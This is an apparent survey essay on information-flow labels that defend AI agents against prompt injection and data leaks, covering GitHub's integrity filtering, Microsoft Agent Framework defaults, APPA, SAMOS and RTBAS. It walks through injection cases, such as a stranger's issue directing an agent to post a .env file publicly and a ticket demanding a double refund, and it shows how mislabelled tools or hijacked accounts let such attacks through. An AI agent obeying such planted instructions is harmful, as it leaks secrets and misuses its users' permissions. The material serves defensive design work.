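A repository's visibility is a much weaker basis for integrity labels than for confidentiality labels, because it determines who may read the repository, while integrity depends on who could have influenced its contents. According to pkg.go.dev, the two are connected because only collaborators can land changes in a private repository, so its files count as trusted, while anyone can write files for a public repository by submitting a pull request (a proposed change).

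This reasoning applies a different test to each kind of repository. If trust depends on who can merge a change, public files should be trusted too, since outsiders can't merge their own pull requests there either. If it depends on who wrote the text, public files are untrusted, but many private files also become doubtful, because collaborators can check in other people's libraries, sample documents and bug reports pasted from customers' emails.

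GitHub already labels build logs untrusted for this reason, even in private repositories. A sentence from a downloaded package is therefore untrusted if the agent reads it in a build log, but trusted if the agent reads it in a copy of the package that a developer has added to the repository.

Suppose a developer saves a customer's bug report as a file in a private repository, and the report contains an instruction to post the company's configuration in a public comment. The agent's context stays trusted after it reads the file, so a sink that accepts either a trusted action or a permitted flow allows the comment. If the developer had pasted the same report into an issue, GitHub would have labeled it untrusted, and the sink would have blocked the call.

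Labelling private files untrusted would still let an agent with the label (U, private) comment inside the same repository under permitted flow, since everyone who can see the comment can already see the files. The agent would need approval only at sinks that require a trusted context, perhaps those that merge code or run it. For an agent that mostly writes and runs code, that could still be a lot of approvals, which may be why GitHub chose the looser label.

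*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests a compromise for a similar case, files that the user uploads but may not have written. Every value that the agent extracts from such a file would carry a tag such as `from_user_upload`, and policies could keep tagged values out of irreversible actions, such as external emails, unless someone grants an exception. A similar tag for repository files could let a cautious policy treat them differently from the user's own request.

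Permission to write is better evidence of integrity than visibility is. GitHub (2025) uses it in an optional mode that shows agents only contributions to public repositories from collaborators with push access. But collaborators can still paste in a stranger's text.

### Separate policies for separate owners

A plain reader list also loses information when the agent combines data. After the agent has read Priya's and Marco's emails, its label is {Alex}, which doesn't show whose list excluded whom. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels that keep this information. Myers and Liskov wanted to let people share data with programs they didn't trust, such as code downloaded from the web, and still control where those programs sent it.

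In their model, a label names every owner of the data and gives each owner a separate reader set. The effective readers are the people who appear in all the sets. Suppose a report combines Priya's sales figures with a hiring plan that belongs to Omar:

L = {Priya: Priya, Alex, Dana; Omar: Omar, Alex, Marco}

effective readers = {Priya, Alex, Dana} ∩ {Omar, Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Even the two owners may not read the combined report, because each would see the other's material. Each owner can relax only their own part of the label:

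- If Omar adds Dana to his set, the effective readers become {Alex, Dana}, because Priya already allows Dana.
- Omar can't admit Marco. His own set already includes Marco, and only Priya's set keeps Marco out.
- If Priya adds Marco to her original set, the effective readers become {Alex, Marco}.
- If Priya removes her policy entirely, Omar's set alone applies, and the effective readers are {Omar, Alex, Marco}.

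When a program combines two labels, the result keeps every owner from both. If an owner appears in both labels, the program intersects that owner's two reader sets. An owner who appears in only one label places no restriction on the other. In symbols,

- owners(L₁ ⊔ L₂) = owners(L₁) ∪ owners(L₂)
- readers(L₁ ⊔ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o)

where readers(L, o) means everyone if o is not an owner in L. Any program may make a label stricter by adding owners or removing readers. To add readers to Priya's set, or to remove her policy, a program needs authority to act for Priya.

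With a single merged list, the software would have to ask both owners before showing the report to Dana, even though Priya had already agreed. It also couldn't tell Alex whom to ask about Marco. With separate sets, an approval prompt could show that Priya's policy excludes Marco, but the sets wouldn't determine whether Alex may answer on her behalf. The agent designs described so far use merged lists, which are simpler to store and compare.

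Myers and Liskov show how separate policies support a longer chain of work in a medical study:

1. A patient's history starts with the label {patient: patient, hospital}.
2. A program with authority to act for the patient removes names and other identifying details. It gives the extracted data the label {researchers: patient, researchers}.
3. The researchers want to use another party's statistics package, so they change the reader set to themselves and the package.
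4. The package combines the data with its own private database. The result has the label {researchers: researchers, package; package: package}, so only the package may read it.
5. The package removes its own policy from the result, and the researchers can now read it.
6. The researchers remove their policy and publish.

The package never gains the right to release patient data, because it is a reader, not an owner. It also doesn't have to open its database to anyone. The patient's protection depends mainly on step 2, where a trusted program hands control to the researchers. If that program leaves in a detail that identifies the patient, the study exposes the patient even if every later step follows the rules.

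Readers in this model can be groups, as they often are on real access lists. A policy that lets the sales department read a document also lets everyone who may act for the department read it. Adding a member to the department gives that person access to every document shared with it, without any change to the documents themselves. Myers and Liskov therefore require access control on the membership records as well.

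### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Ordinary access control determines who can open a file but not what they do with it afterwards. If Alex may read Priya's document, Priya cannot control whom he tells. Myers and Liskov developed their model to provide that control. Using an access list as a confidentiality label for an agent has the same purpose, but it requires two assumptions the owner never stated: that everyone on the list may receive the contents in any form, and that nobody else may receive them without a special release.

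Either assumption can be wrong. The label is too strict if Priya is happy for Alex to pass the headline figure on to his team. She may also have given an auditor temporary access to a file without wanting him to keep a copy. Permitted flow lets the agent email him a copy, which he would still have after she removed him from the access list.

In Myers and Liskov's bank example, a customer's account has the label {customer: bank, customer}. The bank can read the account but can't add readers, because it isn't an owner. By contrast, some document services let anyone who can edit a file share it further, so "editor" on an access list covers both people whom the owner trusts to release the contents and people who only needed to fix a typo.

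Many access lists are also broader than the owner would choose today. Suppose someone shares a reorganisation plan through a company-wide link because that was quicker than naming eight people. The label is then "all staff", and permitted flow allows the agent to quote the plan to any employee. Every employee could already open the plan, but most didn't know it existed, and an agent that searches every file it can reach may well find it and include it in a summary.

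Looking up readers at the last moment, as GitHub's client does, catches changes the owner has made to an access list, but not a contractor whom the owner forgot to remove. An email's recipients are fixed when it is sent, so someone who has since moved to a competitor remains a permitted reader of the old thread. A destination's readers can also change: Microsoft's policy for chat channels checks the members at the time of the call, but people who join later may be able to scroll back and read the message. Myers and Liskov propose that trusted code check an output's label against the real world before creating it. If several people can collect pages from a printer, for instance, the printer's label must name them all.

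Organisations can partly make up for loose access lists by classifying documents. Microsoft Purview, for example, lets a company define sensitivity labels such as "Confidential", which staff or automatic rules attach to files. An agent could require both the sensitivity label and the access list to permit a release, so it would not send out a reorganisation plan marked confidential without asking, even if everyone could open its link. The company would still have to decide how the agent should treat unlabelled files, since these may be harmless or may not have been classified yet.

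### Purpose, people and combinations

Even an accurate, current reader list doesn't record why someone wants the data. Shim and colleagues argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and how they are related to the data's owner. Suppose Mark emails his diagnosis to his manager, Jane, and to a personnel officer so that they can arrange sick leave. The officer is now a permitted reader, so if the officer later asks Jane's agent for background on candidates for promotion, permitted flow allows the agent to send the diagnosis again.

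FlowSeal asks for a purpose when an agent requests permission to share records, so the owner can consider that purpose before deciding. But in the formal definition, once the owner agrees, the recipient is trusted for those records and the new label doesn't include the purpose, so consent to one use would also cover later ones. Adding purposes to labels would help only if the software could determine what a recipient intends to do, and the recipient's own statement is weak evidence of that.

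Access lists can also leave out the person the data describes. In one scenario from Shim and colleagues, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily tries to get it. If Mark emailed Jane the diagnosis himself, the email's readers are {Mark, Jane}, and the label correctly excludes Emily. If a colleague emailed it to Jane, the readers are {colleague, Jane}, so the agent couldn't send Mark his own diagnosis without approval. A system that treats the sender as the owner would also let the colleague release it to Emily.

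FlowSeal tries to avoid this by recording who each sensitive record is about separately from who may receive it. The person concerned can register the record, or software can infer the entry from contacts and access lists. The first method works only if Mark knows that Jane's assistant holds his diagnosis. The second has trouble with the colleague's email, because the sender field names the colleague and only the text mentions Mark.

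Some facts become sensitive only when someone puts them together. Suppose one spreadsheet lists sick leave by employee number and another matches employee numbers to names, and both are open to all staff. The combining rule gives

all staff ∩ all staff = all staff

so the agent may send any employee a table of named colleagues and their sick leave. Each owner made a reasonable decision about one file, and neither decided anything about the combination. The rule can restrict the result to people who may read both files, but it can't exclude someone who may read both.

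The last step of the medical study has the same weakness. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable as long as the study has so many patients that nobody can extract information about an individual from the results. The label does not depend on the number of patients, so the researchers have to judge this themselves. In another example, a program checks passwords and answers only yes or no. Someone who tried every possible password could work out the contents of the database from the answers, but the programmer releases each answer because they have decided that it reveals little enough.

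## Defaults and precedence set by platforms and administrators

The platform, meaning the library or service that runs an agent, needs a label for everything the agent reads. Usually neither the tool's author nor an owner has labelled the data, because few tool authors write labels and a weather forecast or a web page has no access list that could supply one. The platform therefore needs a rule for missing labels, and for many tools that rule determines what the agent may do.

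### Three rules for a missing label

Suppose a company connects its agent to a customer-support system through a tool called `get_ticket`, which has no labels. A ticket contains whatever the customer wrote and the customer's address and order history, so an accurate label would be (untrusted, private). The platform can't determine this on its own, so it can treat the data as untrusted and private by default, treat it as trusted and public, or record the label as unknown and resolve it only when a check at a sink requires it.

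| Rule | Label on the ticket | Summarise it for the user | Refund the customer (needs a trusted context) | Quote it on a public page (needs public data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | (untrusted, private) | runs | blocked | blocked |
| Assume it is safe | (trusted, public) | runs | runs | runs |
| Record "unknown" | not yet settled | runs | depends on a label found at this point | depends on a label found at this point |

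Assuming the worst happens to give the right label here, but a tool that looks up the company's opening hours would get the same label, and the agent then couldn't put the hours on the company's website without approval. The rule is also hard to apply literally to reader sets, because the strictest set is empty and would stop the agent from showing the ticket even to the user who asked for it. A platform would have to use a less strict set, such as the user alone.

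If the platform treats unlabeled data as trusted by default, a customer can write a request for a double refund into a ticket, and the planner may carry it out. Every check would pass, so the developer would get no sign that a label is missing.

Recording "unknown" avoids guessing and shows that no one has chosen a label yet. Under the other rules, a platform's default label of "private" looks exactly like one an owner chose. Someone still has to supply the answer eventually, though, and the software needs a procedure for getting it.

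### Partial labels and casts

*APPA* works out such a procedure, based on gradual typing, in which programmers can leave parts of a program without types and add them later. The context has a partial label (L, Q). L is an ordinary label, computed from the sources whose labels the software knows, and Q is the set of sources whose labels it doesn't know yet. In the notation used so far, partial labels combine as

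(L₁, Q₁) ⊔ (L₂, Q₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, Q₁ ∪ Q₂)

An unlabelled result therefore leaves L alone and adds one entry to Q. "Unknown" has no position between trusted and untrusted.

Suppose the agent has read Priya's sales email, labelled (T, {Alex, Priya}), and then a ticket from the unlabelled tool. Alex asks the agent to email Priya a summary of both, and the mail tool requires permitted flow.

1. Priya is a permitted reader in L, but the ticket is still in Q, so the software can't yet approve the call.
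2. The software runs a *cast*, a trusted program that someone has registered in advance to give this kind of source a concrete label. It might look up who can open the ticket. Here it returns λ = (U, {Alex, Priya, Dana}).
3. The software compares λ with the cast's ceiling, the mildest label that this cast may assign. If the ceiling is (U, all staff), λ is strict enough. An answer of (T, everyone) would fail on both counts.
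4. The software removes the ticket from Q and joins λ into L, which gives (T, {Alex, Priya}) ⊔ (U, {Alex, Priya, Dana}) = (U, {Alex, Priya}).
5. Priya is still a permitted reader, so the email goes out.

If nobody has registered a suitable cast, or the cast fails, the software rejects the call and reports that the value has no established label, so an administrator can see which tool needs attention. The software doesn't look up a label until a sink requires one, so unlabelled data can pass through any number of intermediate steps first.

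No cast can loosen L, because the software only joins new labels into it. Even if the casts are wrong, the final label is at least as strict as the join of L and the ceilings of all the casts that ran.

*APPA* also proves a stronger result, that any check that passes with casts would also have passed if someone had labelled every tool in advance. This holds only if every cast is *sound*. A cast is sound if the label λ that it returns is at least as strict as λᵤ, the label that complete advance labelling would have given the source u. The proof takes one step. If λᵤ ⊑ λ for every source, then

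L ⊔ (all the λᵤ) ⊑ L ⊔ (all the λ)

and a sink that accepts the stricter label on the right also accepts the milder one on the left.

If a cast isn't sound, only its ceiling limits the damage. Suppose the ticket is an employee's complaint about a manager, which only the personnel department should read. A cast that labels it (U, all staff) stays within its ceiling, and the agent is then allowed to email the complaint to the manager. Even a sound cast can be wrong about the data, because λᵤ is what an annotator would have written, and annotators make mistakes. The third rule thus postpones the choice of a label source. A lookup in an access list is probably a good cast, while a classifier that predicts the label from the text is riskier.

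Software that hides untrusted text from the planner must hide or show each result when it arrives, before the data reaches a sink. If the planner reads a result that a cast later labels untrusted, the planner has already read any instructions in it.

A tool that reads and sends data in a single call causes a related problem. *APPA* gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. Before the call, the context's readers include outsiders, so a check on the context label passes, and by the time the result comes back with its own label the email has gone. *APPA* solves this by joining in the label that the tool declares for its result before the call runs:

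{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}

The outside recipient is not in this set, so the software blocks the call. But an unlabelled tool provides no label for the software to join in, so the software may identify the ledger as confidential too late.

### The default in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES. It uses fixed defaults where *APPA* would record "unknown". According to Microsoft, the software looks for a label in three places, in this order:

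1. On each item that the tool returns. A single call can return some items that the planner may read and others that the software hides from it.
2. On the tool, in a field called `source_integrity`, which applies to everything the tool returns.
3. On the tool's inputs. A tool that summarises an untrusted bug report produces an untrusted summary, and its author doesn't have to write anything.

Inheriting labels from inputs makes sense for tools that transform data but not for tools that fetch it. If the planner calls a news reader from a trusted context, the inputs are trusted, so strangers' text would come back labeled trusted. Microsoft therefore recommends setting `source_integrity` on tools that bring in outside data. A declared value replaces the label from the inputs, which creates a smaller risk. If a tool's author declares its output trusted, any untrusted text the tool repeats from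 its arguments also comes back labeled trusted.

The library also defaults to (untrusted, public) for results with neither an item label nor a `source_integrity` value. Since the software also inherits labels from inputs in this case, a developer can't tell from Microsoft's description which rule applies and would be wise to label every fetching tool explicitly.

Microsoft has also published two different defaults for tools that developers forget to label. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the May post that announced the feature, van Valkenburg and Tople write that the software treats such tools as trusted and public, and they ask developers whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation lists the default as untrusted and public. Microsoft may have tightened the default after the post, so developers should check the version they have installed.

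Microsoft's documentation describes (untrusted, public) as secure by default because a tool that the developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open". This is true for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality because "public" is the least restrictive of the library's three levels (the others are private and user_identity, for personal data and credentials).

Microsoft's own example shows the consequence. An agent sorts incoming issues in a public repository, using four tools:

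- `read_issue` labels issues from public repositories (untrusted, public).
- `read_file` labels its results private.
- `post_comment` accepts only public data.
- `write_file` refuses to run in an untrusted context.

A stranger's issue tells the agent to read `.env`, a configuration file that often contains passwords, and to post the contents as a comment. With correct labels, the agent reads the file, its context becomes private, and the software stops the comment. Now suppose the developer forgets the label on `read_file`. The file arrives with the default label, and the context becomes

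(untrusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

`post_comment` accepts public data, so under the example's policies the passwords appear on a public page. The cautious integrity default doesn't help, because the issue had already made the context untrusted and this sink doesn't require trust. The library can also hide untrusted text from the planner, an option that is on by default but off in this example. It would probably have hidden the stranger's instruction, but it wouldn't have corrected the label on the file.

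Developers can fix this by setting `default_confidentiality` to private. The file would then arrive as (untrusted, private), and the software would block the comment. But every other unlabelled tool would also make the context private, so one call to an unlabelled weather service would block public comments for the rest of the run.

Microsoft's other suggestion, inferring labels from MCP's behaviour hints, is more selective but wouldn't catch this case. It marks results as private when the tool requires a login. A tool that reads local files usually requires no login and is also closed-world, so `.env` would be labelled neither private nor untrusted.

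Developers are also less likely to notice a missing confidentiality label than a missing integrity label. If the default marks a result as untrusted, the library hides the text from the planner or blocks a later call, which the developer soon notices, whereas a result marked public by default causes no visible failure. Microsoft offers a dry-run mode that tracks labels and logs what it would have blocked, and recommends turning on enforcement once false alarms are rare enough. The log helps developers find labels that are too strict, but it can't reveal a secret that the default labelled public, because the software would not have blocked it.

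### Integrity filtering at GitHub

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows service, agents work unsupervised on recurring repository jobs, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agents read through a gateway and can only propose changes, which separate software checks before applying them. The gateway also labels what the agents read, so the platform assigns the labels.

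The control is a setting called `min-integrity`. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), it replaced an on-off lockdown mode in March 2026. The gateway gives each issue, comment, pull request or commit one of five levels and removes everything below the chosen minimum before the model sees it, so untrusted text doesn't make the context untrusted. GitHub defines the levels as follows, from highest to lowest:

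| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in private repositories; content from trusted bots |
| unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Content from people with no history or no connection to the repository |
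| blocked | Content from accounts on a block list |

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, bases this order on endorsement by maintainers. Once a maintainer merges a stranger's code, that code ranks above the owner's comments, because merging is a form of review. For public repositories, this is a better test than that of GitHub's MCP server, which labels all public files untrusted. For private repositories, the filter uses the same generous default as the server, so a customer's bug report that a developer has pasted into a private issue counts as approved.

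The software that assigns the levels is separate from the software that enforces them. A component called a guard contains the GitHub-specific logic and turns facts such as "this author is a collaborator" into tags. A second component compares the tags with the agent's minimum without interpreting them. Someone has to write a new guard to cover another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, but the enforcement code stays the same.

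If nobody sets a minimum, GitHub applies "approved" in public repositories and no filter in private ones. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so the missing filter matters when a workflow there can also read public repositories. The workflow would then see strangers' issues unfiltered. This combination of private access and unfiltered public issues made the GitHub attack possible. According to GitHub Next, the service tracks the secrecy of data but doesn't yet act on it, so the labels wouldn't stop the leak. The agent would depend on other defences, such as the network firewall and the checks on proposed changes.

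### How maintainers change a level

Maintainers can override the computed level for particular people or items. They can list trusted and blocked accounts, and they can mark an issue with one of GitHub's ordinary tags, such as "human-reviewed" or "needs-security-review". (GitHub calls these tags labels, but they are unrelated to integrity labels until a maintainer gives them a meaning in the settings.) The gateway starts from the base level in the table and applies the first of these rules that matches:

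1. Author on the blocked list: blocked
2. Item has a refusal tag: none
3. Author on the trusted list: max(base, approved)
4. Item has an approval tag: max(base, approved)
5. Otherwise: base

For example, an outside contractor's issue starts at "unapproved" and rises to "approved" if the contractor is on the trusted list. If a maintainer then adds the "needs-security-review" tag, the issue drops to "none", and an agent with the default minimum no longer sees it.

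An approval tag endorses the issue rather than the specific text the maintainer read. The author may be able to edit the issue afterwards, and the new text would apparently keep the old level, because the rules depend only on the author, the tags, the merge status and the repository. Agents can also add tags. One of GitHub Next's examples accepts the tag "triaged" as an approval, so a triage agent that is allowed to add that tag can endorse a stranger's issue for every other agent in the repository.

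An optional feature lets maintainers use emoji reactions for the same purpose. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an account at the "approved" level or higher raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". People already use a thumbs-up to mean "good idea" or "I have this bug too", so once the feature is on, a collaborator who gives a thumbs-up to a stranger's suggestion also tells the agent to trust its text.

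The overrides don't apply to the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts, for instance to download a list of issues. GitHub filters content in these steps by the minimum level but doesn't apply the four lists. If a maintainer blocks a collaborator's account after an attacker takes it over, the account's comments still have a base level of "approved", and a setup step can still download them.

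### How much the filter removes

GitHub publishes reports on what the filter removes from its own workflows, counting one event each time the gateway withholds an item. Its *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 19 March counts 1,543 events in 52 runs over seven days, with 1,473 of the events on 19 March itself. (DIFC stands for decentralised information-flow control, the family of methods that includes Myers and Liskov's model.) The report attributes the jump to heavy issue activity that day, but GitHub also released the version that introduced `min-integrity` on 19 March, which may be a better explanation.

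GitHub's report of 1 April counts 439 events in 13 runs. In each event, the gateway withheld an item at "none" or "unapproved" from an agent that required "approved". A workflow that sorts new issues caused 54% of the events. A week later, GitHub recorded 1,189 events, 940 of them on 6 April, mostly from a workflow that reports on the organisation's health. The weekly count had fallen to 33 by GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) for 18 May. The report for 21 May counts none in the preceding seven days, but the earlier report counts 28 on 18 May alone, so at least one of the two must be incomplete.

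A workflow that lists the same stranger's issue in ten runs produces ten events, so the number of events can exceed the number of distinct items. The counts alone don't show how many items contained attacks or what share of the available items the agents lost. They do show that the default interferes mainly with workflows whose job is to read strangers' issues. GitHub recommends "unapproved" for sorting community issues and "none" for detecting spam. GitHub's April audit of its gateway found the company's own moderation workflow set to "none", so the gateway labelled every item without removing any.

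The agent gets a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. This suits an agent that repairs code, but a report on an organisation's health could undercount open issues, and a reader would have to check the gateway's log to notice. That may be why the April record raises the possibility of relaxing the filter for the health-report workflow.

### Labels from the organisation that deploys the agent

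GitHub can write a guard for its own data, but a company that connects an agent to twenty servers from different suppliers has to find labels for all of them. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a gateway called SAMOS that stores labels for tools instead of for individual data. Each tool has two:

- **read_confidentiality** is high if the tool reads confidential sources and low otherwise.
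- **write_confidentiality** is high if the tool writes to confidential destinations and low if it writes only to non-confidential ones, such as public repositories.

The tool's developer can supply these labels, and the administrator who deploys the tool can add or change them. Ntousakis considers the developer the best source, because they know the tool's inputs and outputs. But the administrator knows which account the tool uses, what that account can open and which other tools are connected. The servers don't need to change, because all calls already pass through the gateway.

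Ntousakis illustrates the design with the attack on GitHub's MCP server. The session starts at low confidentiality and stays there when the agent lists the issues in the public repository. When the stranger's issue leads the agent to try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because it is for high-confidentiality data and the session has read public data.

Refusing at this point stops the attack earlier than the information-flow designs described so far, which would let the agent read the private file and then block the public post. It also stops more legitimate work. A developer might well want the agent to read a public bug report and look for the cause in private code without publishing anything. SAMOS can't distinguish this task from the attack because it has no integrity label, so "public" has to serve as a proxy for "untrusted" in this example.

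Labels on tools are also too coarse for the case study. GitHub's `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is right for every call. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report each file's confidentiality, which makes the tool's author the label source again. Alternatively, the tool's author could split it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`, and the planner would have to pick the right one. The evidence for SAMOS is a walk-through of this one attack, so it doesn't show how often an administrator would choose the right labels for an unfamiliar server.

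The design assumes that tools behave correctly and don't try to leak data. If a tool labelled as a reader of public files also opens private ones, the gateway has no independent way to detect it. As a partial remedy, Ntousakis allows optional annotations listing the network addresses, folders, environment variables, programs and software libraries each tool needs. The administrator can turn these into restrictions on the container in which the tool runs. A tool that adds numbers, for example, gets no access to the network or files.

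Administrators can make a label true by restricting what a tool can reach, whereas the tool's author can only describe it. If a tool can open only a folder of published documents, its output is public whatever its author intended. An access key that works only for public repositories does the same for GitHub's server. But restricting access can't make text trustworthy, since a stranger may have written part of a published document.

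Somebody still has to label every tool by hand, and Ntousakis expects this to limit how far the method scales and to produce inconsistent labels across organisations. Administrators at two companies could label the same mail server differently, and an agent that worked at one would stall or leak data at the other.

### When label sources disagree

Suppose three parties have labelled Priya's sales email. The mail tool's author considers everything on the company's server internal and labels it (T, all staff). Priya's choice of recipients gives the reader set {Alex, Priya}. The server accepts mail from outside, so the administrator marks everything on it as untrusted but does not set a reader label.

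The existing systems would resolve this differently. In Agent Framework, the most specific label takes precedence, so a label on the email would override one on the mail tool. In SAMOS, the administrator can tighten or loosen the developer's labels, and so makes the final decision. That works if the administrator is better informed, but an administrator who replaced Priya's list with "all staff" would let the agent send Marco the figures.

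Another rule is to join all the labels, so that the most restrictive one wins in each category:

- integrity: T ⊔ U = U
- readers: all staff ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex, Priya}

The join of the parties' labels is at least as strict as the true label as long as one party is strict enough about integrity and the same or another party is strict enough about readers. Careless labels from anyone else do no harm, because an extra label can only make the join stricter.

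For the same reason, any party can block work. If a server's developer marks everything private as a precaution, the agent must ask for approval before every public post, and an administrator who knows that some of the data is public can't correct this by adding another label. A hostile server could do the same to obstruct the agent. If the software stores only the combined label, the user can't see who imposed the restriction. Myers and Liskov's separate policies would show this.

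Under this rule, the platform should apply its default only when no source has supplied a label of that kind. If it replaced every missing label with the worst case before joining, an administrator who hadn't specified any readers would be treated as having chosen the strictest reader set, and Priya's accurate list would make no difference. In Agent Framework, explicit labels take precedence over the default. *APPA* leaves the established part of a partial label unchanged until a cast adds something.

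In GitHub's filter, a trusted list or an approval tag can raise a stranger's issue from "none" to "approved", which a join would never allow, but any refusal overrides the approval. If five maintainers give an issue a thumbs-up and one gives it a thumbs-down, an agent with the default minimum trust level doesn't see it. GitHub Next concedes that anything an attacker posts from a hijacked maintainer's account gets "approved" trust.

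Organisations can set the same lists centrally, and the gateway merges each central list with the workflow's own. If a workflow blocks "spam-bot" and the organisation blocks "old-bot", the gateway blocks both. A security team can therefore block an account in every workflow without editing any of them. Merging trusted lists makes the filter looser, because it can only add trusted accounts. If a workflow's author has added a contractor to the trusted list, the security team can't use its own trusted list to remove them. It has to block the contractor or put refusal tags on the contractor's issues one at a time.

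## Labels assigned by models and inference tools

Labelling every tool and file by hand takes more work than most organisations will do, so several research groups have given part of the work to language models or analysis programs. These systems do four different jobs, and a mistake has different consequences in each:

- A model reads an email or a file and gives it a first label. If that label is too loose, every later check relies on it.
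- A program examines a tool and fills in its annotations. One error then affects everything the tool returns.
- A model judges which inputs influenced an output, so that the output need not inherit every label in the context. Mistakes here can be harmless if the software removes the other inputs.
- A model compares a finished message with protected data and decides whether the message may leave. A mistake here is a leak.

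### Labelling data by its content

A model that reads the text can detect details that tool authors and access lists miss, such as an appointment title that reveals an illness or an email that ends with "please keep this between us".

The content of data is weak evidence that it is safe to share or trust. Anyone can write "feel free to share this" in an email. A model that labels a stranger's message as trusted because it finds no hidden instructions is acting as a prompt-injection detector, and attackers have repeatedly evaded such detectors.

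The other label sources leave gaps that a content labeller could fill. In *RTBAS* (2025), Zhong, Chen and colleagues report an AgentDojo case in which the user's text contained a possible injection, which their defence didn't track because they had labelled that text trusted. FlowSeal, the privacy defence from Shim and colleagues, scans each tool result for registered sensitive records. In one test it released an unregistered health detail. A model reading the text might have caught either problem and assigned a stricter label.

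### Inferring annotations for tools

AAIMA infers annotations for tools from their source code, configuration and runtime behaviour, each of which can reveal something the others miss. Source code can show that a tool described as read-only contains a command that deletes files. Configuration can show which account or folder a tool uses, which matters because the same file reader might open published brochures at one company and payroll records at another. Runtime behaviour can show where a tool sent data, but a tool that sent nothing out in fifty observed calls may still send data out in the next one.

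A single accuracy figure would be a poor measure of a program that labels tools as read-only or destructive. Marking a harmless tool as destructive causes needless prompts, but if the program marks a destructive tool as read-only, a client may run it without asking the user. The rate of the second error matters more for security, most of all for tools whose developers have tried to hide what the tools do.

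Unlike labelling emails as they arrive, this kind of inference can finish before the agent reads any outside text, so a stranger who later sends the agent a message can't influence the annotation. The tool's author can still influence it by writing misleading code or comments.

### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed relaxing the combining rule so that an output keeps only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. They tested this on Llama-2, a model family from 2023, so their figures are out of date, but later designs use the same idea.

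Take Alex's reply to Marco, which the ordinary rule labels {Alex} because the agent has read both Priya's email, labelled {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's, labelled {Alex, Marco}. Permissive propagation proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a draft y in response to the request x, using the full context C.
2. The software picks a milder label L′, here {Alex, Marco}, and forms a smaller context C′ from the inputs whose labels are no stricter than L′. Marco's email stays and Priya's drops out.
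3. The software measures how well the model could have predicted the same draft from C′. It accepts L′ if U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ, where λ is a tolerance set in advance.
4. If the draft passes, the software discards it. The model writes a new reply from C′ alone, and that reply gets the label L′.

U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model:

U(y | x, C) = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

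Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the draft's i-th token. Suppose λ is 0.2. A promise to answer next week might have a perplexity of 1.5 with Priya's email and 1.6 without it. The difference, 0.1, is less than λ, so the software accepts the milder label. If the draft quotes the sales figures, its perplexity without her email might be 9, and the label stays at {Alex}.

The fourth step protects the figures even if the third step fails. If the software wrongly treats Priya's email as irrelevant, the model writes the new reply without seeing it. Marco gets a poor or perhaps invented answer, but no figures from the email.

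Siddiqui and colleagues tried two versions. One puts the retrieved documents in the model's prompt. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which mixes the model's own predictions with predictions drawn from similar stored passages:

p(y | x, C) = γ p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) p_LM(y | x)

In this version, the language model processes the documents in advance to build the store of passages. The second term, the model's own predictions, doesn't depend on which documents are in the context, so the software can test a smaller context by recalculating only the first term. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model to report which documents had influenced its answer.

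| Test | Llama-2 size | Documents in prompt | Nearest neighbour | Model's own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up personal records: all correct labels found | 7B | 85.9% | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| | 70B | 85.9% | 57.8% | 12.7% |
| News questions: label loosened where possible | 7B | 56.7% | not tested | not tested |
| | 70B | 39.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Agent conversations: label loosened where possible | 7B | 85% | not tested | 45% |
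| | 70B | 95% | not tested | 80% |

In the first test, each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The model's own report was nearly useless in this test, but the larger model did quite well when it only had to choose between trusted and untrusted.

The news test is probably the better guide to ordinary text. It had 3,465 questions, 647 of which allowed a milder label. When the smaller model's label was loosened, 22.7% of the new labels omitted a label that the correct answer needed. Without the fourth step, each of these omissions would have led to a mislabelled output.

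The paper's headline figure of more than 85% comes from the agent test, which had only 20 conversations where a milder label was possible. Results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets. Someone using the method on real email would have to choose λ without knowing the right answers.

An attacker can make the method less useful by adding distracting text, so that no smaller context reproduces the draft. A trusted person can also endorse a stranger's text by repeating it. If a web page suggests a command and the university's IT administrator sends the same command by email, the administrator's message is enough to produce the answer, so the answer becomes trusted. This is risky if the administrator pasted the command without checking it.

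### Two screeners in RTBAS

RTBAS applies the same idea to each step of an agent's task. It divides the history into regions, each with its own label. Before each step, a screener picks the regions that the step depends on, and RTBAS joins their labels into a label l. RTBAS then masks every region whose label isn't at or below l, and the planner proposes its next tool call from the remaining regions. If l doesn't satisfy the tool's policy, RTBAS asks the user.

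Zhong and colleagues built two screeners:

- **Model as judge.** Markers number the regions, and a second language model names the ones that matter. This takes one extra call, however many regions there are.
- **Attention.** The planner first writes a preliminary output. A small open model then processes the history and this output, and the software measures how strongly each region affected the prediction of each output token. A small neural network turns these measurements into a yes or no for each region.

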